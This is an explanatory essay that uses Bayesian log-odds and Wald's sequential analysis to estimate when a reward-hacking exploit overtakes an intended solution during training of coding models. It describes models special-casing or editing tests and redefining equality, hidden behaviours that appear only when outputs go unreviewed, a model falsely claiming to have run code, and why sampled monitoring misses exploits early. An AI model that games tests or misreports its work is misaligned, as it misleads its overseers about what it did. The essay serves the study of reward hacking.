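# How much training a better-fitting exploit needs to overcome a low prior: the log-odds arithmetic

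## Exploits, priors and counting evidence in bits

Engineers train machine-learning systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score stands in for something harder to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of programming models, explains that this happens because the reward only partly specifies the objective, so training strengthens anything that satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution.

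A network may also be very unlikely to hit on a particular way of cheating. Log-odds let us compare how improbable the cheat is before training with how much better it scores during training, because both can be measured in bits. If a cheat starts twenty bits behind the honest solution and gains two bits each time it scores better, the two become equally likely after about ten such occasions.

### A coding task with two ways to pass

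*Coding or Cheating?* describes training environments in which a model learns to write code by fixing real bugs. Designers pick a bug fix from a public software project, restore the code to a point before the fix, and give the model a description of the bug. The environment then runs hidden tests on the model's code. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' own fix. Each attempt is called an episode, and it earns reward if the model's code passes the tests.

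Passing the tests only approximates fixing the bug. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks. The issue described a change to how the function escape() formats its output. The developers changed two functions to keep them consistent. A patch that changes only escape() leaves the code that processes web addresses inconsistent with it, but still passes every test because no test exercises that code.

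The intended solution is the behaviour the designers wanted, here a complete fix. An exploit is a rival that scores at least as well by using a flaw in the signal. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense, for a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the developers' fix.

Both patches pass in the escape() case, so the score does not favour either in training. An exploit fits the signal better only if the intended solution loses points on some episodes where the exploit does not. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such episodes on purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. One of their tasks asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the right answer is 2 (12 and 18), but they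 changed the test to require 3. Every correct program now fails, and a program that recognises those inputs and returns 3 passes. The models were only evaluated on these tasks, not trained on them, and the instructions told them to put the written description first. Leading models of 2025 took such shortcuts anyway, often on large multi-file tasks and less often on small self-contained ones.

Bad tests also occur without anyone planting them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developer-written tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a wrong one may pass too. However, some tests appear to reject correct patches. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce details missing from the task description, and flagged 23% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench and 35% in another. When they relaxed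 the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. These figures come from benchmarks and depend on automated judges, though the judges wrongly flagged only 4% of the tasks known to be fine. A test that rejects correct work creates an exploit only if there is some other way to pass it.

The intended solution can also lose points because the problem is hard. In the training environments of *SimHack* (2026), a program earns half a point for compiling and three points for passing either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole. Exploiting the loophole earns 3.5 points in total, the same as solving the problem, so the exploit gains the model nothing on a problem it can solve. On a problem it cannot solve, an honest attempt that compiles earns only 0.5, so the exploit gains it three points.

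In the example used here, a model trains on many thousands of coding tasks. Most are clean episodes, in which the tests are sound. A few are exploitable episodes, in which a test has a wrong expected value that a program can satisfy by special-casing. The intended solution is "do what the description asks", and the exploit is "do what the tests check". Over the whole run, the exploit matches the training signal more closely.

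### Odds, and what evidence does to them

The exploit may still be far less probable than the intended solution, and Bayes' rule weighs a low prior against a better fit. Alan Turing explained the rule simply in a research paper from the Second World War, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which became available in typeset form in 2015. The probability of an event, given some evidence, is the proportion of cases in which we may expect it to happen. The odds are that probability divided by the probability that the event does not happen, so a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4.

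Turing wrote of a case where one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die from other causes. If a man died in bed, how likely is it that he died of heart failure?

The prior odds on heart failure, before anyone hears about the bed, are 1 to 4. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, so heart failure has a likelihood of 2/3 and the other causes have a likelihood of 1/4. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 8/3. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, or 2 to 3. The probability of heart failure has risen from 20% to 40%.

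For the two rival solutions to the coding task, the rule reads:

P(exploit | data) / P(intended | data) = [P(exploit) / P(intended)] × [P(data | exploit) / P(data | intended)]

The vertical stroke means "given". Each posterior probability on the left is a prior times a likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is the same for both posteriors, so it cancels, and we don't have to compute it by summing over every network that training could have produced.

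### Adding up the evidence

With thousands of episodes there are thousands of likelihood ratios to multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the data = log-odds before the data + log of the likelihood ratio

Log-odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. Machine-learning software usually uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

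| Bits | Odds | Probability of the less likely side | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.69 |
| 3.3 | about 10 to 1 | about 1 in 11 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | about 1 in a thousand | 6.9 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | about 1 in a million | 13.9 |
| 30 | about a billion to 1 | about 1 in a billion | 20.8 |

Turing's example of the dead man shows how the addition works. Turing adds that the man's father died of heart failure, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, which has a ratio of 10. The earlier fact and these two are worth about 1.4, 1.3 and 3.3 bits, which makes 6. Adding the prior odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits, gives +4 bits, which is 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

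Another example in the same paper is closer to the case of an improbable exploit. Three messages in a new cipher all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, which could be a rule of the cipher or chance. Turing guessed that the prior probability of such a rule was about one in five million, or 22.3 bits against. If there is no rule, a given pair of letters turns up in a given place once in 676 times, so each message adds 9.4 bits in favour of the rule. The rule stands at −12.9 bits after one message, −3.5 after two, and +5.9 after three, which is about 60 to 1 on. As probabilities, these are roughly 1 in 7,000, 8% and 98%. The log-odds rise by the same amount with each message, but the probability stays near zero for most of the climb and then rises very fast. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives an example of the slow part, in which a hypothesis at −30 bits receives 5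 bits of support and, at −25, is still far less likely than its alternatives.

Turing used this method at Bletchley Park. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts that the codebreakers there scored hypotheses about the settings of the German navy's Enigma machine by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because sums are easier to compute than products. Turing called a factor of ten a "ban", after the town of Banbury, where the worksheets were printed, and he mostly counted in tenths of a ban, or decibans. A bit is about three decibans. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, brought the practice into statistics after the war under the name "weight of evidence". *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) notes that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already used that phrase in 1878. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule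 as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

According to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Turing also saw that one could estimate in advance how many trials the accumulated evidence would need to reach a chosen threshold. For an exploit, the threshold is zero bits, where the exploit and the intended solution are equally probable. The exploit's prior deficit is the number of bits by which it starts below zero.

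Three cautions come with the method, and all of them matter for exploits.

The pieces of evidence must be independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. Good notes that this usually requires both hypotheses to be "simple", meaning that each one fixes the probability of every outcome. A single, fully specified program is simple in this sense, but "the exploit" covers a family of tricks. Zhong and colleagues found models editing the tests, special-casing the inputs, and redefining the equals sign so that every comparison was true. The likelihood ratio for a family is a weighted average over its members, and the weights shift towards the best-scoring members as evidence comes in. The running sum is therefore exact when comparing one fully specified exploit with one fully specified intended solution, but only approximate for families.

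Comparing two hypotheses also leaves out all the others. Turing called his own argument about the cipher "to some extent fallacious" for this reason. The letters might be fixed for one day only, or they might stand for a common pair such as TH. In the coding case, the odds can favour the exploit over the intended solution by a thousand to one even when a third behaviour, perhaps a different cheat, is more probable than either.

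Finally, the evidence is about how the tests score programs, which may differ from what the designers intended. Good credits Turing with the observation that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. If some tests have wrong expected values, the true hypothesis here includes those values, so more data of the same kind favours the exploit. The designers' intent affects the total only through the prior, to the extent that networks happen to favour the intended solution before they see any data.

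### Treating training as a draw from a prior

Applying any of this to a neural network requires a large assumption, that training works as if it drew a network at random from a prior after reweighting every candidate by how well it fits the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) give a concrete version in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* A function's prior probability is the chance that a network computes it when the parameters are filled with random numbers. The posterior is the distribution of functions left after discarding every draw that gets any training example wrong. In practice, useful networks are instead trained by an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random draw and changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Mingard and colleagues answer their title's question with "Well, almost", because the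 two procedures matched closely in small classifiers. The assumption is an idealisation that is useful only if it predicts what happens in experiments, and it should fail for some kinds of training.

The idea that SGD resembles Bayesian inference is older than that work, and it came with conditions from the start. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which moves toward the best-fitting parameters and then fluctuates around them. With suitable settings, the distribution of the parameters it visits there approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) writes the posterior probability of a set of parameters as proportional to e^(−C), where C is the total cost over the training data plus a penalty term that acts as the prior. SGD would sample from that distribution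 if the noise in its steps were constant, equal in all directions and of one particular strength. A real training run is unlikely to meet all three conditions exactly.

The two ways of measuring fit give very different answers about exploits. In the version that throws away every imperfect draw, one wrong expected value reduces the intended solution's likelihood to zero. The exploit then wins after a single exploitable episode, however low its prior was, provided that the prior was not zero. In the graded version, a mistake adds only a finite loss. If the exploit's loss on the data is lower by one nat, its odds improve by a factor of e, or 1.44 bits, so a large prior deficit can persist for a long time. Only the graded version lets us keep a running count of the evidence. However, a reward for passing tests is not a loss in nats, and how many bits a point of reward is worth depends on the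 training method.

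## The tally and its crossover point

The tally of log-odds starts at −D, where D is the exploit's prior deficit in bits, and each episode adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

Exploitable episodes move the tally up, by an average of a bits. Clean episodes leave it alone if the exploit does just as well on them as the intended solution, and move it down if the exploit does worse. Call that average loss c. If a share q of all episodes is exploitable, then n episodes contain on average qn exploitable ones and (1 − q)n clean ones, so the expected tally is

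−D + qn × a − (1 − q)n × c = −D + n[qa − (1 − q)c]

The part in square brackets is the average change per episode, called the drift, d. The expected tally reaches zero when nd equals D, which gives the crossover point:

n* = D / d, where d = qa − (1 − q)c

If the drift d is zero or negative, the expected tally never climbs to zero, so there is no crossover point, and more training on the same mix of episodes doesn't help the exploit.

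The numbers for the coding model here are chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured on any real system. The exploit, "do what the tests check", starts 30 bits behind, or about a billion to one against. One task in fifty has a wrong expected value, so q is 0.02. Each of those tasks gives the exploit half a bit, so two of them double its odds. Both solutions pass the other 49 tasks, so c is 0. The drift is therefore 0.01 bits per episode. The exploit needs 60 exploitable episodes to make up 30 bits, and one episode in fifty is exploitable, so n* is 3,000.

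### When clean episodes count against the exploit

An exploit may well do slightly worse than the intended solution on clean episodes, for instance because a habit of special-casing inputs sometimes breaks a program that would have passed. Good gives an example in which the tally can move in both directions. A die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which adds one bit to the tally for "loaded", and every other face multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts 0.32 bits. On average, the tally gains about 0.12 bits per throw if the die is loaded and loses about 0.10 if it is fair. It would break even if the die showed a six about 24% of the time.

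In the coding example, suppose that each clean episode lowers the exploit's log-odds by 0.005 bits. That is a hundredth of what an exploitable episode adds, but there are 49 clean episodes for each exploitable one, so together they cancel 49% of the gain. The drift falls from 0.01 to 0.0051, and the crossover moves from 3,000 to about 5,900 episodes. If each clean episode lowers the log-odds by 0.01 bits instead, the crossover moves to 150,000 episodes. Above roughly 0.0102 bits, which is a/49, the clean episodes lower the log-odds more than the exploitable ones raise them, and the exploit falls further behind as training goes on.

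Near that limit, small changes in the share of flawed tests, q, also have a large effect on the crossover. With c at 0.005, fixing half of the flawed tests lowers q from 2% to 1% and moves the crossover from about 5,900 episodes to 600,000, while fixing slightly more than half removes it.

A conditional exploit behaves as intended on clean episodes and exploits the flaw only where it is present, so its c is zero or close to it. However, it also has to recognise the flaw, which probably lowers its prior.

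### Which inputs matter most

The table changes the running example one input at a time.

| Change | Crossover (episodes) | Compared with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds 10 times worse (D = 33.3) | 3,332 | 11% later |
| Prior odds 1,000 times worse (D = 40.0) | 3,997 | 33% later |
| Prior odds a million times worse (D = 49.9) | 4,993 | 66% later |
| Exploitable episodes half as common (q = 0.01) | 6,000 | 2 times as late |
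| Exploitable episodes 10 times rarer (q = 0.002) | 30,000 | 10 times as late |
| Advantage 10 times smaller (a = 0.05) | 30,000 | 10 times as late |
| Clean episodes cost 0.005 bits | about 5,900 | nearly 2 times as late |

Making the exploit a million times less likely at the start delays it less than halving the number of flawed tests.

Each exploitable episode multiplies the exploit's odds by the same factor, about 1.41 here. If its prior odds are ten times worse, it needs another 3.3 bits to make up the difference. That takes about 332 more training episodes, whether the exploit started at one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The frequency q, however, affects how long every bit takes. If exploitable episodes are ten times rarer, each bit, including the first 30, takes ten times as long to gain.

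The advantage a is already in bits, so it also sets the speed. People who think in factors can misjudge that speed. Multiplying the odds by 1.41 per episode may not sound very different from multiplying them by 1.04, but the exploit needs ten times as many episodes at 1.04.

The same caution applies to D, the prior deficit in bits. The crossover n* is insensitive to the prior probability but proportional to D, so if an estimate of D based on some measure of complexity is wrong by a factor of two, n* will be wrong by the same factor.

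A rough estimate of the prior can therefore be good enough for a forecast. If D is somewhere between 20 and 40 bits, the prior odds are uncertain by a factor of a million, but the crossover must fall between 2,000 and 4,000 episodes. If instead D is known exactly but q and a could each be three times too high or too low, the crossover could fall anywhere from about 330 to 27,000 episodes. So it seems better to put effort into counting flawed tests and measuring how many bits each one is worth than into estimating the prior to a third digit. This no longer holds if the uncertainty about D runs to hundreds of bits.

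### How quickly the exploit takes over

If the exploit and the intended solution are the only two candidates, the exploit's probability after n episodes is

P = 1 / (1 + 2^(D − nd))

The tally is −10 bits after 2,000 episodes (odds of 1 to 1,024) and +10 bits after 4,000 (odds of 1,024 to 1). A probability of 1% is 6.63 bits below even odds, and 99% is 6.63 bits above. Moving from 1% to 99% therefore takes 13.26 bits, or about 1,330 episodes at 0.01 bits per episode, from roughly episode 2,340 to episode 3,660.

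The rise from 1% to 99% takes 13.26 bits for every exploit, so a larger deficit delays the takeover without slowing it down. With D at 100 bits, the crossover comes at episode 10,000, and the rise still takes 1,330 episodes. A lower drift delays the takeover and also makes it slower.

Halfway to the crossover, at 1,500 episodes, the exploit has made up 15 bits of its 30-bit deficit, but its probability is still only about 1 in 33,000. Someone monitoring training by checking a few hundred samples for exploits would almost certainly find none.

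### Wald's identity and the scatter of the crossover

So far we have followed only the tally's average. In a real run, exploitable episodes arrive by chance, so the tally is a random walk with drift, meaning a sum of random steps whose average is not zero. It reaches zero sooner in some runs than in others.

The mathematics for this comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the data determine when to stop collecting. The codebreakers' scoring at Bletchley Park was an early case, and according to Good, the statistician George Barnard invented the method independently. Its main developer was Abraham Wald, who set it out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In Wald's test, an observer adds up log-likelihood ratios and stops when the total reaches an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other. The Encyclopedia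 of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* credits Wald with showing that this takes considerably fewer observations on average than the best fixed-size test with the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer on average.

Nobody stops a training run because an exploit has reached even odds, and there is no lower limit. But one of Wald's results still applies. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* states it as

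E(Y) × E(N) = E(S_N)

Here E means the expected value, Y is a single step, N is the number of steps taken before stopping, and S_N is the total at that moment. The steps must be independent with the same average, E(N) must be finite, and the decision to stop must depend only on the steps so far. For the exploit, we stop when the tally first reaches zero. By then it has gained D bits, at an average of d per step, so the expected number of episodes is D/d.

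Wald's identity gives the *average time* at which individual runs reach zero. The result is the same as the earlier formula for when the *average tally* reaches zero, although in other problems these two times often differ.

They match exactly only if the tally lands on zero. Usually the last step carries it slightly past zero, which is called the overshoot. The running example has none, because 60 steps of half a bit make exactly 30 bits. Overshoot matters when the steps are large. Suppose only one in twenty of the flawed tests helps the exploit, but each of those is worth 10 bits. The average advantage is still 0.5 bits per flawed test, and the drift is still 0.01 bits per episode. If D is 31 bits, the formula gives 3,100 episodes. But the exploit needs four of these large steps, which come once in a thousand episodes on average, so the true average is 4,000 episodes.

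*Low-rate renewal theory and estimation* (Fellouris, 2013) quotes Gary Lorden's general limit on this error, which is that the average overshoot is at most the average squared upward step divided by the drift. For the 10-bit steps, the limit is 10 bits, compared with the actual 9. *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families* (Kalimulina and Kelbert, 2026) tightens limits of this kind for a class of walks that step both ways and drift upward only slightly. An exploit whose gains barely exceed its losses on clean episodes follows roughly this kind of walk.

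A second identity of Wald's, which Fellouris also uses, gives the scatter. When overshoot is negligible, it says that

variance of the crossover time ≈ n* × (variance of one step) / d²

In the running example, a step is half a bit with probability 0.02 and zero otherwise, so its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.0049. Multiplying by 3,000 and dividing by 0.0001 gives a variance of 147,000 for the crossover point, or a standard deviation of about 383 episodes. Roughly two runs in three cross between episodes 2,620 and 3,380.

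After 3,000 episodes, the tally averages zero across runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 bits. It is quite ordinary for one run to have odds of 14 to 1 against the exploit and another to have odds of 14 to 1 in favour.

Averaging the tally in bits over many runs and then converting it to a probability underestimates how often the exploit turns up early. At episode 2,340, the average tally corresponds to a probability of 1%. But if a laboratory trained many networks, each on its own random sequence of tasks, and each ended up with the exploit at the probability its own tally implies, about 6% of them would have it by then. Most of those would have happened to meet unusually many flawed tests early on.

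The scatter depends on more than the drift. Three changes increase it:

- **Fewer, stronger episodes.** With the 10-bit steps and D back at 30, the exploit needs three of them. The average crossover is still 3,000 episodes, but the standard deviation is about 1,730.
- **Clean-episode costs.** With c at 0.005, the standard deviation is about 1,060 episodes on an average of 5,900. With c at 0.01 it is about 138,000 on an average of 150,000, so the formula says little about any particular run.
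- **Noise within episodes.** Good reports Turing's finding that if the total evidence for a true hypothesis has a bell-shaped distribution, its variance in nats is twice its average. Evidence that averages 16 decibans, a factor of 40, then has one chance in six of coming out below 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5. If the exploit's evidence behaved this way, a total averaging 30 bits would have a standard deviation of about 9 bits, and the crossover one of about 930 episodes.

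The rule that an exploit with negative drift never catches up also has exceptions because of chance. With c at 0.011, just over the limit, the tally falls on average, but in about one run in six thousand it would still reach zero at some point before falling for good. When the drift is exactly zero, the tally eventually reaches zero in every run, but the average wait is infinite.

### Odds across many networks and the behaviour of one

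If training drew each network from the posterior, and many networks were trained separately on the same 3,000 episodes, a tally of zero after those episodes would mean that as many networks had the exploit as the intended solution. It would not mean that a single network behaves well for 2,999 episodes and then changes its behaviour at the next one.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tests posterior odds against a population of trained networks. It clusters the solutions from many SGD runs and compares each cluster's share of the runs with its share of an approximate sample from the Bayesian posterior. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior sample. The two distributions agreed almost entirely after the researchers tempered, or rescaled, the SGD distribution. They chose the strength of the tempering by how well it fitted, so some of the agreement comes from that choice.

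The effect of this sort of rescaling on the tally depends on what it acts on. Raising all the posterior odds to some power multiplies the whole tally by a constant. A tally of zero stays at zero, so the crossover doesn't move and only the width of the takeover changes. If the constant multiplies the evidence but not the prior, it changes a and c, and the crossover moves in inverse proportion. A constant of one half would move it from 3,000 episodes to 6,000.

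A single network also has the difficulty of getting from one solution to the other. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a case small enough to check. Their network compresses six input features into two numbers and reconstructs the inputs from them. Its solutions look like regular polygons, with a feature at each corner. The pentagon is simpler than the hexagon but has a higher error, 0.069 compared with 0.048. As with the intended solution and the exploit, the favoured candidate (the pentagon) fits worse than the disfavoured one (the hexagon).

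Theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training examples. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. They then trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples, well past the switch. The networks moved through various four-cornered solutions, and some went on to the pentagon, but the researchers did not observe any going from pentagon to hexagon.

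Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. The solutions may be far apart, or the networks between them may do much worse than either, so that small improving steps don't lead from one to the other. The move might also be possible but very improbable at each step. They do conjecture that when a network jumps from one solution to another during training, the posterior has a matching switch. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. If the conjecture holds more widely, the odds would have to cross over before a network picks up the exploit, but the crossover would not be enough to make it happen. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from a network with only two hidden dimensions.

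Their formula also has a term that the simple tally leaves out, a complexity penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Between the pentagon and the hexagon, each tenfold increase in data adds about 5 bits to the deficit, so D is not quite constant. The evidence still overtakes this penalty easily, because it grows in proportion to the data.

### Assumptions behind the formula

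The tally assumes that episodes are independent, but flawed tests often have a common cause, such as one careless developer or one faulty script. If they arrive in batches of ten, the exploit needs six batches, which come once every 500 episodes. The average crossover is still about 3,000 episodes, but the standard deviation roughly triples, to around 1,200. If the ten tests in a batch all contain the same mistake, they may also provide less evidence than ten separate ones, because a solution that predicts the first mistake already predicts the rest. Repeating the same tasks is the extreme case. In a strict Bayesian count, a repeated example adds no evidence, although an optimiser keeps adjusting the network on it.

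The formula multiplies a by the number of exploitable episodes, which assumes that the advantage is the same in every one. If the intended solution gets better at the tasks it used to fail, or the network has less left to learn from each new flawed test, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the crossover comes later than D/d. The formula also assumes that the share q stays constant, which it won't if engineers repair tests during the run.

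The tally assumes that the intended solution and the 30-bit exploit are the only candidates. Suppose there is also a cruder cheat that starts 10 bits behind the intended solution and gains a quarter of a bit per exploitable episode. It overtakes the intended solution at episode 2,000, and the 30-bit exploit doesn't overtake the crude cheat until episode 4,000. At episode 3,000, when the exploit and the intended solution are even, the crude cheat is 32 times as probable as either, and each has a probability of about 3%.

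The probabilities of different exploits also add up. If 1,024 exploits each start 30 bits behind the intended solution and gain at the same rate, together they start only 20 bits behind. At episode 2,000, a network is as likely to have one of them as the intended solution, though the odds against any particular one are still a thousand to one.

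## How large the prior deficit is

The coding example assumed a deficit of 30 bits. For a real exploit, researchers can estimate the deficit D from the share of parameter settings that produce each solution, from the number of bits needed to describe each solution, or from how often the model already cheats before training starts. These estimates can differ enormously, because the first two describe a whole network and can reach a billion bits, while the third describes only one behaviour.

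### Shares of parameter space

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. So one could measure D by training many networks on clean episodes, where both solutions score the same, and counting how many networks learn each solution. If the intended solution turns up 1,000 times as often as the exploit, D is about 10 bits.

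This works only if gradient descent finds each solution about as often as random draws from the prior would. Mingard and colleagues tested this on networks trained on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each trained network by how it labelled 100 further images. About 10^30 labellings are possible, and a network of this size could produce any of them while still fitting the training data. The researchers trained a million networks from random starts, stopped each one when it made no training errors, and counted how often each labelling appeared.

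They sampled the labellings of random networks that fit the data from a Gaussian process, which describes what randomly initialised networks compute when their layers are infinitely wide. For the common labellings, the frequencies under training and under random sampling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both procedures. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random draws 1.61%.

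An error of that size in D would move the crossover only slightly. But we can learn little from a million training runs about labellings rarer than one in a million, or 20 bits, so a 30-bit exploit would almost certainly not have shown up. Mingard and colleagues calculated Bayesian probabilities for much rarer labellings and found that the probabilities fell steeply as the number of errors rose, but could only conjecture that gradient descent follows the same pattern. Their tasks were also simple two-way classifications.

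Scherlis and Belrose (2025) used a method that needs only one trained network in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They moved the network's parameters in random directions until its predictions had shifted by 0.01 nats on average. They then used those distances to estimate the chance that a random initialisation would land in the same region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated chance was one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits.

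A network with the intended solution has a similarly tiny probability, so an exploit does not start 1.2 billion bits behind. D is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the method is far too coarse to measure a difference of 30 bits. Scherlis and Belrose note that the simplest version of their estimator usually gives results millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improved it by sampling the flatter directions more often, but say it is still unclear how accurate the result is.

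The choice of cutoff also matters. In Pythia, the region shrank roughly as the cutoff raised to half the number of parameters. (The corresponding exponent for the training loss is the local learning coefficient.) A cutoff four times stricter would therefore add one bit per parameter, or about 31 million bits. These extra bits cancel out of D only if both networks' regions shrink at the same rate.

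The method can still show which of two networks has the lower prior, if the difference is large enough. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers to low error on the same data, but "poisoned" one with an extra term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller share of parameter space than the other. This fits the idea that solutions which generalise badly start with a prior deficit. However, Scherlis and Belrose call the strong claim that training is equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks.

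### Description lengths

An efficient code uses −log2 p bits to describe an outcome of probability p, so a solution that takes L bits to describe has a prior of 2^(−L).

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe two ways to count the bits. A two-part code first describes the model and then describes the data with the model's help:

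total length = length of model + length of data given the model

In the coding example, the exploit's model part is 30 bits longer than the intended solution's. Its data part is half a bit shorter for each exploitable episode. The crossover comes when the two solutions have equal total length.

Nobody knows how to find the shortest description of a large network, but prequential coding avoids the need to describe the network. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained or partly trained model. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the correct labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's prediction, so a label to which the model gave high probability takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that label and repeat the process for the next one. They end up with the same trained network without sending any parameters. The total length of the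 message is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it trained on that example.

Some of those bits encode noise that no model could predict. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new examples, and call the remainder the excess description length. If a model averages 0.5 bits per example over 1,000 training examples and its final test loss is 0.3 bits per example, the excess is 200 bits. With random labels the excess is about zero, because memorising them does not help the model predict new ones.

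For an exact Bayesian learner, the excess over a given solution's own code length for the data is at most −log2 of that solution's prior. This is because the learner's probability for the data is a sum over all solutions, so it is at least that one solution's prior times its likelihood. Gradient descent has no such guarantee because it may learn inefficiently, and Donoway and colleagues show that the excess depends on the training algorithm. They have developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet cover models that learn from rewards.

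*Bits That Count* (2026) finds that the amount of information a model needs from training depends heavily on what it already knows. If the model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of its best performance, while teaching it a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

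David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, found a similar dependence on the base model. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen base model, and looked for the smallest compressed file that kept 90% of the improvement. The same three datasets needed different file sizes on different base models, and their ranking by file size also changed. An exploit therefore has no single description length that applies to every model.

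The number of bits stored is also a poor guide to the number that matter. David and colleagues compared two compressed versions of one adapter. The version that reproduced the weights slightly more accurately kept only 3% of the improvement, while the other kept 86%. File sizes are also only upper limits on the bits needed, since a better compression scheme might use fewer. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for some abilities, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 3,200 bits.

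### The starting model's own behaviour

If the starting model uses the exploit in a share p of its attempts and the intended solution in nearly all the others, D is about −log2 p. For an exploit used in one attempt in a thousand, D is about 10 bits. If the exploit rate stays the same but the model reaches the intended solution only one time in ten, the exploit is 100 times less common than the intended solution, and D falls to 6.6 bits.

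These attempts need to come from exploitable episodes. If one test in fifty is flawed, a model that cheats on every flawed test cheats in 2% of all episodes. Counting all episodes would give an apparent deficit of 5.6 bits, even though the model already cheats whenever a test is flawed.

Sampling also quickly stops working as exploits get rarer. If 300 attempts contain no exploit, p is probably below 1%, so D is probably above 6.6 bits, but D could be 7 or 700. Researchers can instead add up the model's log-probabilities for the text of one particular cheat, but this covers only one wording, and any particular correct program is also improbable.

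Two models can also behave the same when sampled and still be very different distances from the exploit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answer, along with five controls that always behaved well. They tried ten prompting attacks that did not use this trigger, 100 times each on every model. The misbehaving models and the controls showed the bad habits at indistinguishable rates.

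The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of its bad habit while changing only 5% of the parameters. The models with a hidden habit learned to show it everywhere faster than their controls did, even though sampling detected no difference in p. The difference in speed disappeared when they trained too few parameters, because neither model learned, and it shrank or disappeared when they trained too many.

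Kane and colleagues also tested seven models that other researchers had built, one of which had a hidden habit of hardcoding test cases. When 10–20% of the adapter's parameters were trained, that model learned a related cheat, looking up answers in a forbidden archive, more readily than the base model did. The hidden habit had been built in deliberately, but the effect also appeared in an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When 5% of the adapter's parameters were trained, it learned to falsely claim that it had run code, reaching 64% of the level seen with full training. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0% of that level.

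For fine-tuning, the useful prior deficit D is relative to the starting model, so the billion-bit figures for random initialisation are irrelevant. The exploit's frequency in samples is the easiest quantity to measure, but it can greatly overstate the deficit when the exploit needs a trigger that the samples lack.

### What shrinks the deficit

A conditional exploit can reuse the whole intended solution and add an exception, so D is only the length of the exception. If a model has about a million concepts available, picking out one takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. The exception "when a test contradicts the description, follow the test" must specify a condition and an action, which takes about 40 bits plus a little for connecting them. The billion or so bits that describe the rest of the network are common to both solutions, so they cancel.

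The length of the exception doesn't depend on how often it applies. In a simple model by Donoway and colleagues, a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average prediction by πΔ bits. Rarity therefore lowers only the benefit of the exception, which is the qa in the drift.

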